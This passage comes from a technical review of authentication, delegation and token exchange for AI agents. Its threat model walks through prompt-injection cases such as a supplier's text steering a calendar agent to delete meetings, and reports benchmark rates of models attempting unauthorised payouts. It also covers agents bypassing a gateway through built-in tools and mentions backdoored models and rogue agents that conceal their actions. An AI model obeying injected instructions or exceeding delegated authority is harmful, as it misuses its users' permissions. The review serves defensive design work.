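The matrix would not catch the supplier's attack, though. Bu lists ten classes of claim, including which agent is acting, who authorised the task and whether the delegation is still current. The class closest to the attack covers the tool that an agent calls, and in Bu's example the gateway checks whether the call is within the delegated scope. Deleting a meeting is within that scope. None of the ten classes covers whether an action serves the purpose the user gave permission for. At most, the matrix could show that the phrase "for the right reason" is unsupported, since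 a draft using it would have to name a field that carries the reason and a party that checks it.

### Whether the delay does harm

How much the missing analysis matters depends partly on what people use now. Agents commonly connect to tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each of which offers one or more tools. IAMDevBox, a blog about identity software, repeats a widely quoted count of more than 5,200 MCP servers, in which 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth.

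Astrix Security examined open-source server code for its October 2025 report, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, and found that 88% of the servers needed some kind of credential. About 2,750 used long-lived keys or similar secrets, and about 440 used OAuth.

These percentages describe code in public repositories, not how much that code is used. A weekend project counts as much as a server that thousands of companies depend on, and companies' private servers aren't counted. Astrix also sells products that protect this kind of credential, so it had an interest in the result. The count is a year old, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable one for 2026. It is decent evidence that static keys were common in 2025, but it can't reliably show what share of agent traffic depends on them today.

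If the picture is even roughly right, it is a reason to publish early. An agent with a static key is just as vulnerable to the supplier's invitation as one with an AIMS identity. It probably also has wider access, and its key may stay valid for years. Moving it to short-lived credentials and limited tokens would be an improvement even before the threat model is finished. If Kasselman and colleagues had waited until they could describe every attack, these agents would have gone longer without a usable alternative.

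The case for waiting gets stronger as companies build on the design. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake have all released services that let workloads log in without static API keys, and he describes this as real systems adopting the AIMS model. He has a stake in describing it that way, and the companies may well have developed the idea independently. Still, OAuth's history suggests that once enough products use a method, removing it takes many years.

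The draft's claims have also become stronger. In March its abstract offered "a model" for authentication and authorization. By June, Kasselman and colleagues proposed "best practices", and the July version adds that the draft defines best current practices for combining the standards. An engineer who reads that will reasonably assume somebody has checked the combination for new attacks.

For this reason the "TODO Security" placeholder was probably less harmful than the two paragraphs of references that replaced it. The placeholder was obviously unfinished, but a busy implementer may take the references as a sign that the analysis is done.

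## A threat model for an agent acting on someone's behalf

A threat model for Alice's agent must start with what she and her company could lose. Her calendar entries need to stay correct, and some need to stay private. The company also has to protect the agent's keys and tokens, the rules that limit the agent, and the logs it would need after an incident. Alice's permission also needs protection, because an attacker who can steer the agent can use that permission without holding the token.

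*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists these principals: the user, from whom all authority derives, the main agent, any sub-agents that take on part of the task, the tools, and the authorization infrastructure. The last of these includes the login system, the service that issues tokens and the components that enforce decisions. The supplier has no authority over Alice's calendar, so he appears only as a possible attacker.

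Information passing between these parties crosses several trust boundaries. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. The calendar.read scope lets Alice's agent read her meetings, but each further disclosure needs its own permission, whether the agent sends them to a language model hosted by another company, passes them to a sub-agent, or mentions them in a reply to the supplier.

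### Whether to trust the language model

The most important assumption is whether the agent's model is trustworthy. Designers can count the model's refusals as a defence only if they trust it. Otherwise, they must assume that an attacker may choose every tool call it proposes.

Dantuluri and Sundi take the stricter view, which they call the untrusted-model property. Even if an attacker completely controls the model's output, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, or to use a stolen credential away from the workload that credential belongs to. The agent's actions must also leave a trail that lets investigators attribute them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) similarly puts the agent's ordinary code and tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it.

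Much of the evidence for this assumption comes from differences between models. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) tested 14 attacks in a simulated network of organisations whose agents handled student records. The tests used five models, five wordings of each attack and three repeats, and a panel of models voted on whether each attack had failed. Prompt injection always succeeded against two models but failed 93% of the time against another. The five included small or old models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current models.

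Mellafe Zuvic reports results for 27 models, some of them much newer. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. GPT-4o-mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. The test environment blocked the actions, so these percentages count attempts rather than successful attacks. The comparison of the two averages has no confidence interval. In the tests for *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' actions from a separate machine, the most expensive model wasn't the safest.

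Buying a model that scored zero reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the score applies only to the attacks in one benchmark, and attackers can change the wording. Mistral Large attempted the dangerous action in 2.7% of Mellafe Zuvic's trials when the injected instruction was crude, and in 45.9% when the same action looked like a necessary step in the user's task. The effect isn't universal, since the rate for Latam-GPT in Spanish fell from 24% to 4%. A model might also contain a backdoor that makes it choose an attacker's action when a trigger phrase appears. Detecting such backdoors is still an open research problem, but a check on the tool call works the same way whatever caused the call.

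It therefore makes sense to treat refusals as a bonus and to set the agent's permissions as if the model never refused anything.

A design that doesn't trust the model has to trust other components. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for limiting what agents may do, depends on a policy engine, a gateway, cryptographic keys, and labels for where data came from, and the operator has to configure the policy and labels correctly. It also assumes that no tool call can bypass the gateway, an assumption that is easy to violate. The tests for *aiAuthZ* included two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were left on alongside an external gateway. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request.

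Kasselman and colleagues keep credentials away from the model, but they don't state whether a service may rely on the requests the model chooses.

### Stolen credentials and the wrong program

A credential thief copies a key or token from a log, a tool or the agent's machine and uses it elsewhere. This works wherever a service accepts possession of a credential as proof of identity. Short credential lifetimes limit the damage, and tying a token to the agent's key makes a stolen token useless without that key.

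Some credentials in the AIMS draft lack this protection. Anyone who holds a JWT-SVID, one of the SPIFFE formats that Kasselman and colleagues list, can use it, much like a short-lived API key. An agent may also exchange its main credential for one that an older system accepts, and the new credential may be much easier to steal and reuse.

The protection gained by tying tokens to keys also depends on how the agent's identity is checked. When Dantuluri and Sundi gave a simulated thief the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token, the token worked. An attacker who controls the agent's machine may not need to copy anything, since he could have the agent sign requests for him.

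An impostor gets the provisioning component to issue a genuine credential to the wrong program. This breaks the assumption that the agent's name still refers to the software the company approved. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung write in *AI Identity* (2026) that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". A check that looks only at which cluster a program runs on would pass both Alice's scheduler and a malicious program that someone started on the same cluster.

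Anyone with a model's weights and an agent's settings can run many copies of the agent, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that no one can enforce uniqueness without tying an instance to particular hardware. For platforms that host many agents, Carleton proposes identifiers that the platform can never reassign. This would keep a new agent from inheriting an old one's permissions, but it wouldn't alone stop two copies from sharing an identifier.

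The usual defence is to check more closely what is running. Nguyen and Husain compared the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its standing instructions with the approved versions. This check stopped every attempt to swap the model. Without it, every attempt succeeded, because the replacement did its job and nothing looked wrong. For altered standing instructions, the check raised the share of failed attacks from 27% to 100%.

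The perfect scores aren't surprising, since the simulation compared values inside a single program. Between real companies, the receiving company would depend on a report from the machine running the calling agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised machine can falsify that report. Hardware-based evidence might help, but they did not build it.

### Text and tools from other people

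The supplier only has to write something the agent will read. Mellafe Zuvic lists emails, web pages, support tickets, product descriptions, tool results and messages from other agents as possible routes. The attack breaks the assumption that instructions in the text an agent reads come from someone entitled to give them, and it turns the agent into a confused deputy.

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operating system let a compiler write to any file in the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the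 billing records.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise access to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and he didn't have one.

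Alice's agent is in a position close to that of Hardy's compiler. The supplier has no authority over her other meetings, so his instruction to delete them would fail if it carried only his own authority. But the model receives Alice's request and the supplier's description as one body of text, and its output doesn't reliably show which of them led to a tool call. The compiler, by contrast, had separate code for statistics and debugging output. A capability for Thursday's meeting alone would protect the rest of the calendar, if someone could work out in advance that the agent needed to change nothing else.

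Identity checks do very little to stop prompt injection. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, injection failed 51% of the time with no defences and 52% with all four of their blocking layers on. Tokens with narrow permissions limit the damage but don't prevent it, as with dishonest clients in OAuth. In a simulated payment service that Mellafe Zuvic describes, two models received a message resembling ordinary business email fraud, and both attempted the unauthorised payout in all ten trials.

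Someone who runs a malicious tool can plant instructions in its description or results, or supply false discovery data. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues lets an agent look up, at runtime, which authorization server protects a tool. It also lets an authorization server learn about an unfamiliar agent from a document that the agent's operator hosts. Whoever controls this data could send the agent to the wrong server or give a fake agent a respectable name. South warns that open registration, which lets any client sign up without authenticating, fills a server's records with anonymous clients.

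These attacks break the assumption that providers describe their tools and services honestly. Tokens that name one recipient help because a malicious tool's operator can't reuse them at the calendar service. Zhou and Zhang also describe a scheme in which providers sign each version of a tool's definition, so an agent can detect changes. But the signature only shows who wrote the definition, which doesn't give the agent a reason to follow it if the signer is a stranger.

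OAuth's advice is still changing, and a July draft by Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026) would update RFC 9700 and five older RFCs. Current practice lags far behind that advice. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live remote MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. All 119 of the OAuth servers tested in the survey had at least one authentication flaw.

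### Compromised sub-agents and infrastructure

Suppose Alice's scheduler asks a booking agent to find a room and passes along her token. An attacker who controls the booking agent can use the token to change her calendar. The scheduler's designer either assumed that the booking agent would receive only the authority it needed to find a room, or never considered the question. A narrower token limits the damage, but the attacker can still misuse whatever authority remains, and the scheduler's model will read the booking agent's reply, which the attacker also controls.

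Nguyen and Husain tested a simple rule that let an agent read another organisation's records but not have them changed. With the rule, 71% of attacks that tried to change these records failed, up from 16%. Some still succeeded, partly because the rule applied only when an agent called the database's write function. They found no rule to prevent collusion, in which agents combine private data from two offices into a profile, because a legitimate task involving both offices looks the same. Their system flags these requests for later review.

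A compromised issuer is worse, because the attacker can create valid credentials for any agent in the trust domain. An attacker who takes over the policy store can change the rules to allow the deletions without forging anything. Every later check will then work correctly but apply the wrong rules.

Most published designs assume that the authorization infrastructure can't be compromised. Dantuluri and Sundi trust all of it, and *AgentCap* trusts its policy engine, keys and configuration. The versioned, reviewable policies that Kasselman and colleagues ask for would help someone notice a change. But their draft doesn't discuss a compromised issuer, although RFC 3552 singles out this kind of risk.

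Two proposed measures can limit how far the damage spreads. In Nguyen and Husain's design, each organisation's certificate authority can certify only its own agents, and the other organisations can cut off a compromised partner. Carleton proposes a separate issuer for each customer of a platform, which should have a similar effect. Neither measure helps much inside the organisation whose issuer the attacker controls.

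An attacker can also corrupt a policy without a break-in. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of a policy may come from model output at any stage, even if someone drafts the policy offline, because injected text could add an attacker's account to the approved list before the agent runs.

### The user's consent and the audit record

In older software, a click on a button shows fairly clearly what the user wants. South contrasts this with an agent that has to work out what the user has authorised from a forwarded email thread, or from a scanned invoice with a voice command. He also expects people to face thousands of approval requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. An attacker can exploit this habit, or get the agent to present a harmful action as routine.

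Either approach breaks the assumption that a user who approves an action understands and wants it. The AIMS draft's rules on login and confirmation can establish that Alice approved a request, but not that she knew it would cancel her other meetings. Fewer requests would reduce fatigue, but the agent would then need broader permission in advance, which South sees as conflicting with least privilege. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that approval through CIBA, the phone-based method in the AIMS draft, can keep up with autonomous agents.

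An attacker can also target the audit record, altering it to hide an attack or blame another agent. Investigators would then be misled, because they assume the record is complete and true. Nguyen and Husain sign every log entry and include a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry or deleting one from the middle breaks the chain. Removing the most recent entries leaves the chain intact, and can be detected only if someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere.

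The design also uses the organisation's certificate authority key to sign the log. A thief who obtained that key could forge both an agent's identity and the evidence of what it did. Using separate keys would avoid this.

Logs can also expose secrets. Nguyen and Husain store only hashes of each tool call's details, which protects private records but means an investigator needs another source to learn what the agent asked for. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token, because a thief who obtained the log could use any complete tokens in it.

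### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can move or cancel the wrong meeting without being attacked. Alice might have two meetings with the supplier on Thursday, and the agent might move the wrong one. It might also free an hour by cancelling something she cares about more. In both cases her token is genuine, the right agent is using it and nobody has planted any instructions, so the failed assumption is that an unmanipulated agent does what its user meant.

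Zhou and Zhang describe subtler cases. Two plans for the same goal can require different permissions, so a successful result doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. If a confirmation gets lost, the agent may repeat an action that already worked. A queued message may go out after the user withdraws approval for it.

Mellafe Zuvic requires a unique key for certain actions, which lets a service recognise when one is repeated, and narrow permissions limit the damage a mistaken agent can do. But access checks don't make an agent more competent. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, agents completed about as many harmless tasks with all the defences (92%) as with none (91%).

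Otsuka and colleagues add that a model can produce different outputs from identical inputs. A company could test the scheduler on Alice's exact request and still see it make a mistake the next day.

| Threat and capability | Assumption it breaks | Main countermeasures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential thief copies a key or token | Only the agent can use its credentials | Short lifetimes; tokens tied to keys | Control of the agent's machine |
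| Impostor or clone gets a genuine credential | The name refers to the approved program | Stronger environment checks; hardware evidence | False reports from a compromised machine |
| Author of content plants instructions | Instructions come from someone entitled to give them | Narrow tokens; model refusals | Any action the token allows |
| Malicious tool or false discovery data misleads the agent | Services describe themselves honestly | Tokens for one recipient; signed definitions | A signed but harmful tool |
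| Compromised sub-agent uses authority it received | Helpers get only what they need | Narrower permission at each handover | Misuse of the narrower permission |
| Compromised issuer or policy store creates identities or rules | The infrastructure is sound | Separate issuers; policy review | Everything within that issuer's domain |
| Tricked or tired user approves a harmful request | Approval shows understanding | Approval outside the agent; fewer requests | Genuine approval of the wrong action |
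| Someone alters or exploits the audit record | The record is complete and safe to keep | Hash chains; separate keys; no full tokens | Missing entries and missing context |
| Agent makes a mistake or oversteps with no attacker | An unmanipulated agent does what the user meant | Narrow permissions; protection against repeats | Permitted mistakes |

### How Dantuluri and Sundi tested four frameworks

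Dantuluri and Sundi consider four adversaries: a confused deputy, the theft and reuse of a token, prompt injection that gains an agent more permission than its task needs, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. They set five goals:

- A hijacked agent can't go beyond the authority someone delegated to it.
- Each handover can only narrow that authority.
- A stolen credential doesn't work away from its own workload.
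- Operators can promptly revoke a compromised agent's authority.
- Investigators can trace every privileged action to a chain of delegation.

They derive eight requirements from these goals and treat R8 as the one that makes the rest possible. The last column gives their rating of what MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, provides by default.

| Requirement | Threats it addresses | MCP |
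|---|---|---|
| R1: trace each handover of authority back to a person | Confused deputy, sub-agent | Partial |
| R2: only ever narrow authority | Confused deputy, escalation, sub-agent | Absent |
| R3: tie credentials to a workload | Theft | Partial |
| R4: keep credentials short-lived | Theft, escalation | Provided |
| R5: replace keys and secrets automatically | Theft | Partial |
| R6: deliver revocations promptly | Confused deputy, sub-agent | Partial |
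| R7: keep a complete, tamper-evident record | All, after the event | Absent |
| R8: make decisions outside the model | All | Partial |

The other three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, are toolkits for building agents, and they met none of the eight by default. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted program in place of the model and watched whether unauthorised tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen they inspected the code that executes tools, and for MCP they read the authorization specification of 28 July 2026.

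The MCP ratings need some caution. In a second table, which rates standards rather than default configurations, Dantuluri and Sundi mark MCP as lacking R5 and R6 and partly meeting R7, which contradicts the first table on all three. They attribute the disputed revocation feature to OAuth, so the rating may depend on whether a reader counts features that MCP borrows.

They also have a commercial interest, since both work for VotalAI, which sells a product that controls agents' access to tools, and they built a broker to meet the eight requirements. But Mellafe Zuvic, working independently, read the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit, and found that none of them checked by default whether the values in a tool call were authorised. The result for LangGraph is therefore fairly reliable, while those for CrewAI and AutoGen rest on one inspection. None of these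 three toolkits is presented as an authorisation system, and a developer can still add the missing controls.

The AIMS draft would do better against this list because it has rules on logging, short-lived credentials and making decisions outside the model. It is weaker on tying access tokens to keys and on narrowing authority at each handover.

Yet a system could meet all eight requirements and still let the supplier delete Alice's meetings. Dantuluri and Sundi define a confused deputy as an agent that uses valid authority in a way nobody intended. Their goal for a hijacked agent is only that it can't exceed the authority someone delegated. If Alice delegated calendar.write, the deletions don't exceed it. Their broker blocked the confused deputy in their tests, presumably because the authority in that scenario, unlike Alice's, was too narrow to allow the attacker's request.

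### What the OWASP list covers

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, published one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) present the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, as a response to real incidents. Its entries only roughly match the nine threats above.

| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Nearest threat above |
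|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | Author of content |
| ASI02: Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Author of content; mistake |
| ASI03: Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials extend the agent's reach | Thief; sub-agent |
| ASI04: Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component the agent loads | Malicious tool |
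| ASI05: Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that gives an attacker control | No direct match |
| ASI06: Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted information affects later decisions | Author of content |
| ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Impostor |
| ASI08: Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Sub-agent; mistake |
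| ASI09: Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A convincing explanation wins harmful approval | Tricked user |
| ASI10: Rogue Agents | An agent conceals its actions or pursues its own ends | Overreach |

The OWASP list improves on the nine threats in two places, memory poisoning and unexpected code execution. With memory poisoning, the supplier's text could enter the agent's stored notes and take effect weeks later, when nobody is looking at his invitation. With unexpected code execution, injected text could lead the agent to run a command that gives an attacker control of its whole machine. The attacker would then have the agent's keys as well as its permissions, even if the credentials had been kept away from the model.

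No OWASP entry specifically covers a compromised issuer, policy store or audit log. Identity abuse and supply chain vulnerabilities come closest, but a company could address leaked credentials and poisoned tools without considering what happens if an attacker takes over its authorization server. Dantuluri and Sundi assume this won't happen. They also omit tricked users and false discovery data, and they require a tamper-evident log without analysing attacks on it.

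Ordinary errors don't fit neatly into the OWASP list. The list covers cascades, which a single fault can start, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues include misaligned and self-directed behaviour under rogue agents. The login company Auth0 summarises the rogue agents entry as compromised agents that leave their intended scope, which would exclude an honest mistake. An agent that moves the wrong Thursday meeting is neither compromised nor pursuing its own ends, and its mistake may never spread. Dantuluri and Sundi omit this case, since all four of their threats begin with an attacker.

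Nguyen and Husain's newer list of attacks doesn't cover mistakes or tired users either. It does include a certificate authority that vouches for another organisation's agents, as a compromised one might, and a malicious insider, who is missing from the nine threats. Alice herself might tell an agent to export thousands of records that she is entitled to read one at a time, and her approval would be genuine. In the tests, the models refused most such requests even without added defences, so a rule against bulk exports made no measurable difference.

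RFC 3552 would also require the finished statement to cover denial of service, which Nguyen and Husain put out of scope. An attacker could flood the calendar service with requests, but an agent with a valid token could also do this without an attacker, by getting stuck in a loop.

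## Authority passed from one agent to another

Alice's rescheduled meeting needs a room outside the office. Her scheduler can't book one, so it asks a booking agent, which finds a venue and pays for it through a payment service. The payment service receives a charge in Alice's name from a program she has probably never heard of, and must determine whether she authorised the charge.

Whether a service can tell a booking agent from Alice, the user it represents, depends on how the agent got its authority. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, January 2020) distinguishes delegation, in which the agent stays identifiable while it represents Alice, from impersonation, in which the service can't tell the two apart. An agent can impersonate Alice without her password if its token identifies only her, even if that token lasts five minutes and allows a single payment.

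With forwarding, the scheduler gives the booking agent its existing token rather than a new one, and the booking agent presents it to the payment service. The token shows a genuine delegation from Alice to the scheduler, so the payment service wrongly identifies the caller as the scheduler.

### How a token names both the user and the agent

Token Exchange lets an agent swap one token for another at an authorization server. The agent's request contains:

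- a subject_token, which identifies the person the agent is acting for
- optionally, an actor_token, which identifies the party that will use the new token
- optionally, the service where the agent wants to use the new token, and the scope it wants

The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token. In a delegated token, the sub field identifies Alice and the act (actor) field identifies the agent. If that agent hands part of the job to another, the server can nest the previous agent in a second act field inside the first, so that the outermost act field identifies the agent now making the call.

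Jones and colleagues do not require the server to name both parties, so a token from an exchange may still identify only Alice.

Kasselman and colleagues identify the agent in client_id instead. That is enough if each agent has its own registration with the authorization server. But one registration may cover several agents, and requests may pass through intermediaries or cross into another company, as McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual Internet-Draft from April. The draft therefore keeps client_id for the registration and act for the agent. It also requires each act field to identify whose naming system the agent's name comes from, because two companies might both have an agent called "booking".

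### Three handovers with shrinking authority

At 11:00, Alice approves a request that lets the scheduler manage her calendar and spend up to €500 on a room during the next hour. At 11:05, the scheduler exchanges its token for a narrower one and presents that to the booking agent. By 11:10 the booking agent has found a room for €240. It exchanges the token it received for one that the payment service will accept.

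| Claim | Alice to scheduler | Scheduler to booking agent | Booking agent to payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| act | Scheduler | Scheduler | Booking agent, with scheduler nested inside |
| aud | Calendar, booking agent, payment service | Booking agent | Payment service |
| scope | calendar.read, calendar.write, rooms.book, payments.create | rooms.book, payments.create | payments.create |
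| max_spend | €500 | €300 | €240 |
| exp | 12:00 | 11:20 | 11:12 |

The actor stays the same in the middle column because the scheduler is still the one presenting the token. The payment service receives this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme/agents/booking",
    "iss": "acme-login",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://acme/agents/scheduler",
      "iss": "acme-login"
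    }
  },
  "aud": "acme-payments",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "max_spend": "240 EUR",
  "exp": 1788261120
}
```

The max_spend field is invented, since Token Exchange has no parameter for a spending limit. A company that wanted such a limit would have to define the field and make sure both the authorization server and the payment service enforced it.

### The same job with one broad token

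If the scheduler skips the exchanges and forwards Alice's original token, the room still gets booked and the code is simpler. The two approaches differ in what happens if an attacker takes control of the booking agent at 11:10.

| What the attacker gets | New token at each handover | Original token forwarded |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's calendar | No access | Read, change or delete any entry |
| Money | Up to €300 | Up to €500 |
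| Time left | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Agent named in the payment log | Booking agent, acting after the scheduler | Scheduler |
| How the company can stop it | Refuse the booking agent's exchanges | Cancel the token the scheduler also needs |

The €300 limit may not cap the booking agent's total spending. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token normally leaves the old one valid, so the agent could exchange its token five times and receive five payment tokens. If each allowed €300, together they would allow €1,500. To prevent this, the authorization server or the payment service has to keep a running total for the whole job.

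Narrow tokens don't protect the €300 itself, either. The attacker could spend it on a room Alice doesn't want, or pay it to an accomplice, unless the token or the payment service's rules limit who may receive the money.

### Attenuation as a subset rule

Attenuation means that authority may shrink at each handover but never grow. If P(t) is the set of actions a token t allows, including any its holder could reach through further exchanges, the rule for Alice's example is:

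P(payment token) ⊆ P(booking token) ⊆ P(scheduler's token) ⊆ Alice's own permissions

Attenuation requires each new token to have a spending limit no higher than the previous one's and an expiry time no later. The audience is an exception because it changes to the next recipient at each step, so a server can't check attenuation by comparing every field in the two tokens. Because the rule allows equal values, an agent can pass on all its authority and still comply, so designers need a separate reason to choose a small subset.

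An authorization server can enforce the rule by checking every exchange. South notes that this keeps policy in one place and makes authority easier to withdraw, but adds a delay at each handover. The server's own policy has to require the check, because Jones and colleagues mention narrower tokens only as a possibility.

The request format makes it easy for an agent to ask for more access than it needs. If an agent lists several services and several scopes, it asks for every scope at every service. An agent that needs to read at one service and write at another should therefore make two requests, or it may receive permission to write at both.

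The other way is to build the rule into the token. South recommends two formats, macaroons and Biscuit, for changing networks of agents with no central server. A holder can restrict either kind of token without contacting the issuer.

A macaroon uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can produce without the key. The issuer starts with a secret key K, and each new restriction produces a new code from the previous one:

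- s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "payments only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "at most €300")

The scheduler gives the booking agent the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. A service that knows K can repeat the calculation and compare the result with s₂. The booking agent can add a restriction by using s₂ as the next key. It can't remove the €300 limit, because that would require s₁, and HMAC can't be run backwards.

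Any service that checks a macaroon needs the secret key, which also lets it create new tokens. Biscuit avoids this by using public-key signatures, which a service can check with the issuer's public key without being able to create new tokens.

Both formats prevent a recipient from widening a token, but neither makes the sender narrow it first, so a careless scheduler could still hand over its original macaroon. Some recent designs use a model to choose the restrictions. Zhou and Zhang's CAPMAS (2026), for example, selects permissions by comparing their meaning with the task and then enforces them with macaroons. The cryptography guarantees that later agents can't exceed the selected permissions, but it can't ensure that the selection was right for the task.

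### Tying each token to its holder

A basic macaroon works for whoever holds it, and so does an ordinary OAuth token. Mutual TLS can tie an OAuth token to one agent's certificate. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, and the service checks that it matches the certificate used on the connection.

DPoP (Demonstration of Proof-of-Possession) works without client certificates. As Otsuka and colleagues describe it, the agent generates a key pair and signs each web request with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the public key, and the service checks both the token and the signature.

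Either method makes a stolen token useless and would also have stopped the forwarding in Alice's example. The payment service would have rejected the scheduler's token when the booking agent presented it, because the booking agent doesn't have the scheduler's private key. The developer would then have had to use an exchange or deliberately weaken the check.

However, a valid signature only shows that the caller holds the same key as the program that obtained the token. If the provisioning component had given the booking agent's credential to an impostor, the server would tie the token to the impostor's key, and every signature after that would be valid.

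Otsuka and colleagues add that an agent with a copied credential can pose as another agent at any point in a chain, and the next agent has no way to notice.

Token exchange is another weak point. RFC 8693 permits authorization servers to let clients exchange tokens without authenticating, but warns that anyone who steals a token could then trade it for others.

Holder binding also covers only the last agent in the chain. In the profile by McGuinness, a field called cnf (confirmation) identifies the key of the agent presenting the token. It defines no such evidence for the agents nested inside act. The payment service can verify that the booking agent holds the right key, but it has to trust the authorization server about the scheduler.

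### Inside one service and between companies

The payment service may itself consist of several programs that check for fraud, charge the card and send the receipt. It can exchange the token it received for a transaction token limited to this €240 charge, which the programs then pass to one another. Kasselman and colleagues also have the issuer add the caller's IP address and a unique number to the transaction token.

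A payment service that belongs to the venue rather than Alice's company has its own authorization server, which doesn't issue tokens just because her company's server did. For this case the AIMS draft recommends identity chaining:

1. The booking agent sends its token to the company's authorization server and asks for a JWT authorization grant, a signed statement for the venue's server.
2. It presents the grant to the venue's server.
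3. The venue's server checks the grant, applies its own rules and issues an access token for the venue's payment service.

A variant for companies whose services all trust one identity provider starts from the record of Alice's login, so she doesn't have to log in again.

Identity chaining needs an existing relationship between the two companies. Otsuka and colleagues argue that when an agent crosses a company boundary, the receiving service typically has no prior reason to trust the sender's identity provider. The service also can't check whether the sender built the delegation chain properly. Even if the companies trust each other, the venue's server has to translate "payments.create" into its own scopes, and a careless translation could widen the permission Alice gave without invalidating any signature.

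The payment service can judge a request better if it sees the full chain, but the chain also compromises privacy by revealing which agents Alice's company uses. Kasselman and colleagues require exchanges between domains to disclose only the information needed for the decision, but they don't specify whether that includes the earlier agents in the chain.

### Withdrawing authority along the chain

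Suppose Alice withdraws her approval at 11:11, and the authorization server cancels the scheduler's token. Jones and colleagues state that exchanging a token does not tightly link the old one to the new one, and that whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one depends on the system. Unless the company has built its system to pass on cancellations, the payment token works until 11:12. The booking agent could also exchange its own token for a new payment token as late as 11:20.

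For Alice's decision to take effect, the server must know which tokens came from hers, refuse further exchanges, and notify every service that checks tokens without consulting it. Offline tokens are harder to revoke, since agents may have made and passed on restricted copies that the issuer never saw. South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in these systems and finds no clear way to send a revocation down such a chain immediately.

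Services can receive warnings through the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, and OpenID Provider Commands let an identity provider order a service to end a particular user's session. South also proposes limiting how many operations a credential allows, because an agent can do a lot in two minutes. If the payment token allowed only one payment, a late cancellation could cost Alice at most €240.

Cancelling a compromised booking agent's tokens isn't enough, because the agent would still be registered and could ask for new ones. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and its permissions at every connected service.

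A different problem arises when two agents delegate to the same agent. Suppose the company's travel agent also authorises the booking agent to book rooms, and the company withdraws only the scheduler's delegation. Disabling the booking agent would needlessly interrupt the travel agent's work. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a precise rule for deciding which agents lose authority.

They draw agents as points in a graph G, with an arrow e for each delegation. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point. Removing an arrow should revoke exactly these agents:

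T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have such a path, and the backslash means "except". The booking agent keeps its authority because its path through the travel agent remains. If its only path ran through the scheduler, it would lose its authority, and so would any agent that depended on it, even at another company.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, one of the agent toolkits that Dantuluri and Sundi examined. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one source. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals under different rules.

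| Rule for who loses authority | Exactly right | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | Cuts off shared agents that still have authority |
| Everyone below it within the same organisation's domain | 49.0% | Misses agents in other domains |
| VERA | 100% | None, by definition |

The test used VERA's own rule to define the correct answer, so VERA's perfect score isn't evidence that the rule is the right one. The failures of the simpler rules are more informative, but they come from a small set of workflows that Liu and colleagues built, so the percentages may not hold at real companies.

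The rule can fail if software applies it to each withdrawal separately. If the company withdraws both the scheduler's and the travel agent's delegations at once, the software will find another valid path both times and revoke nobody. In the paper's tests on randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The software has to remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before it looks for surviving paths.

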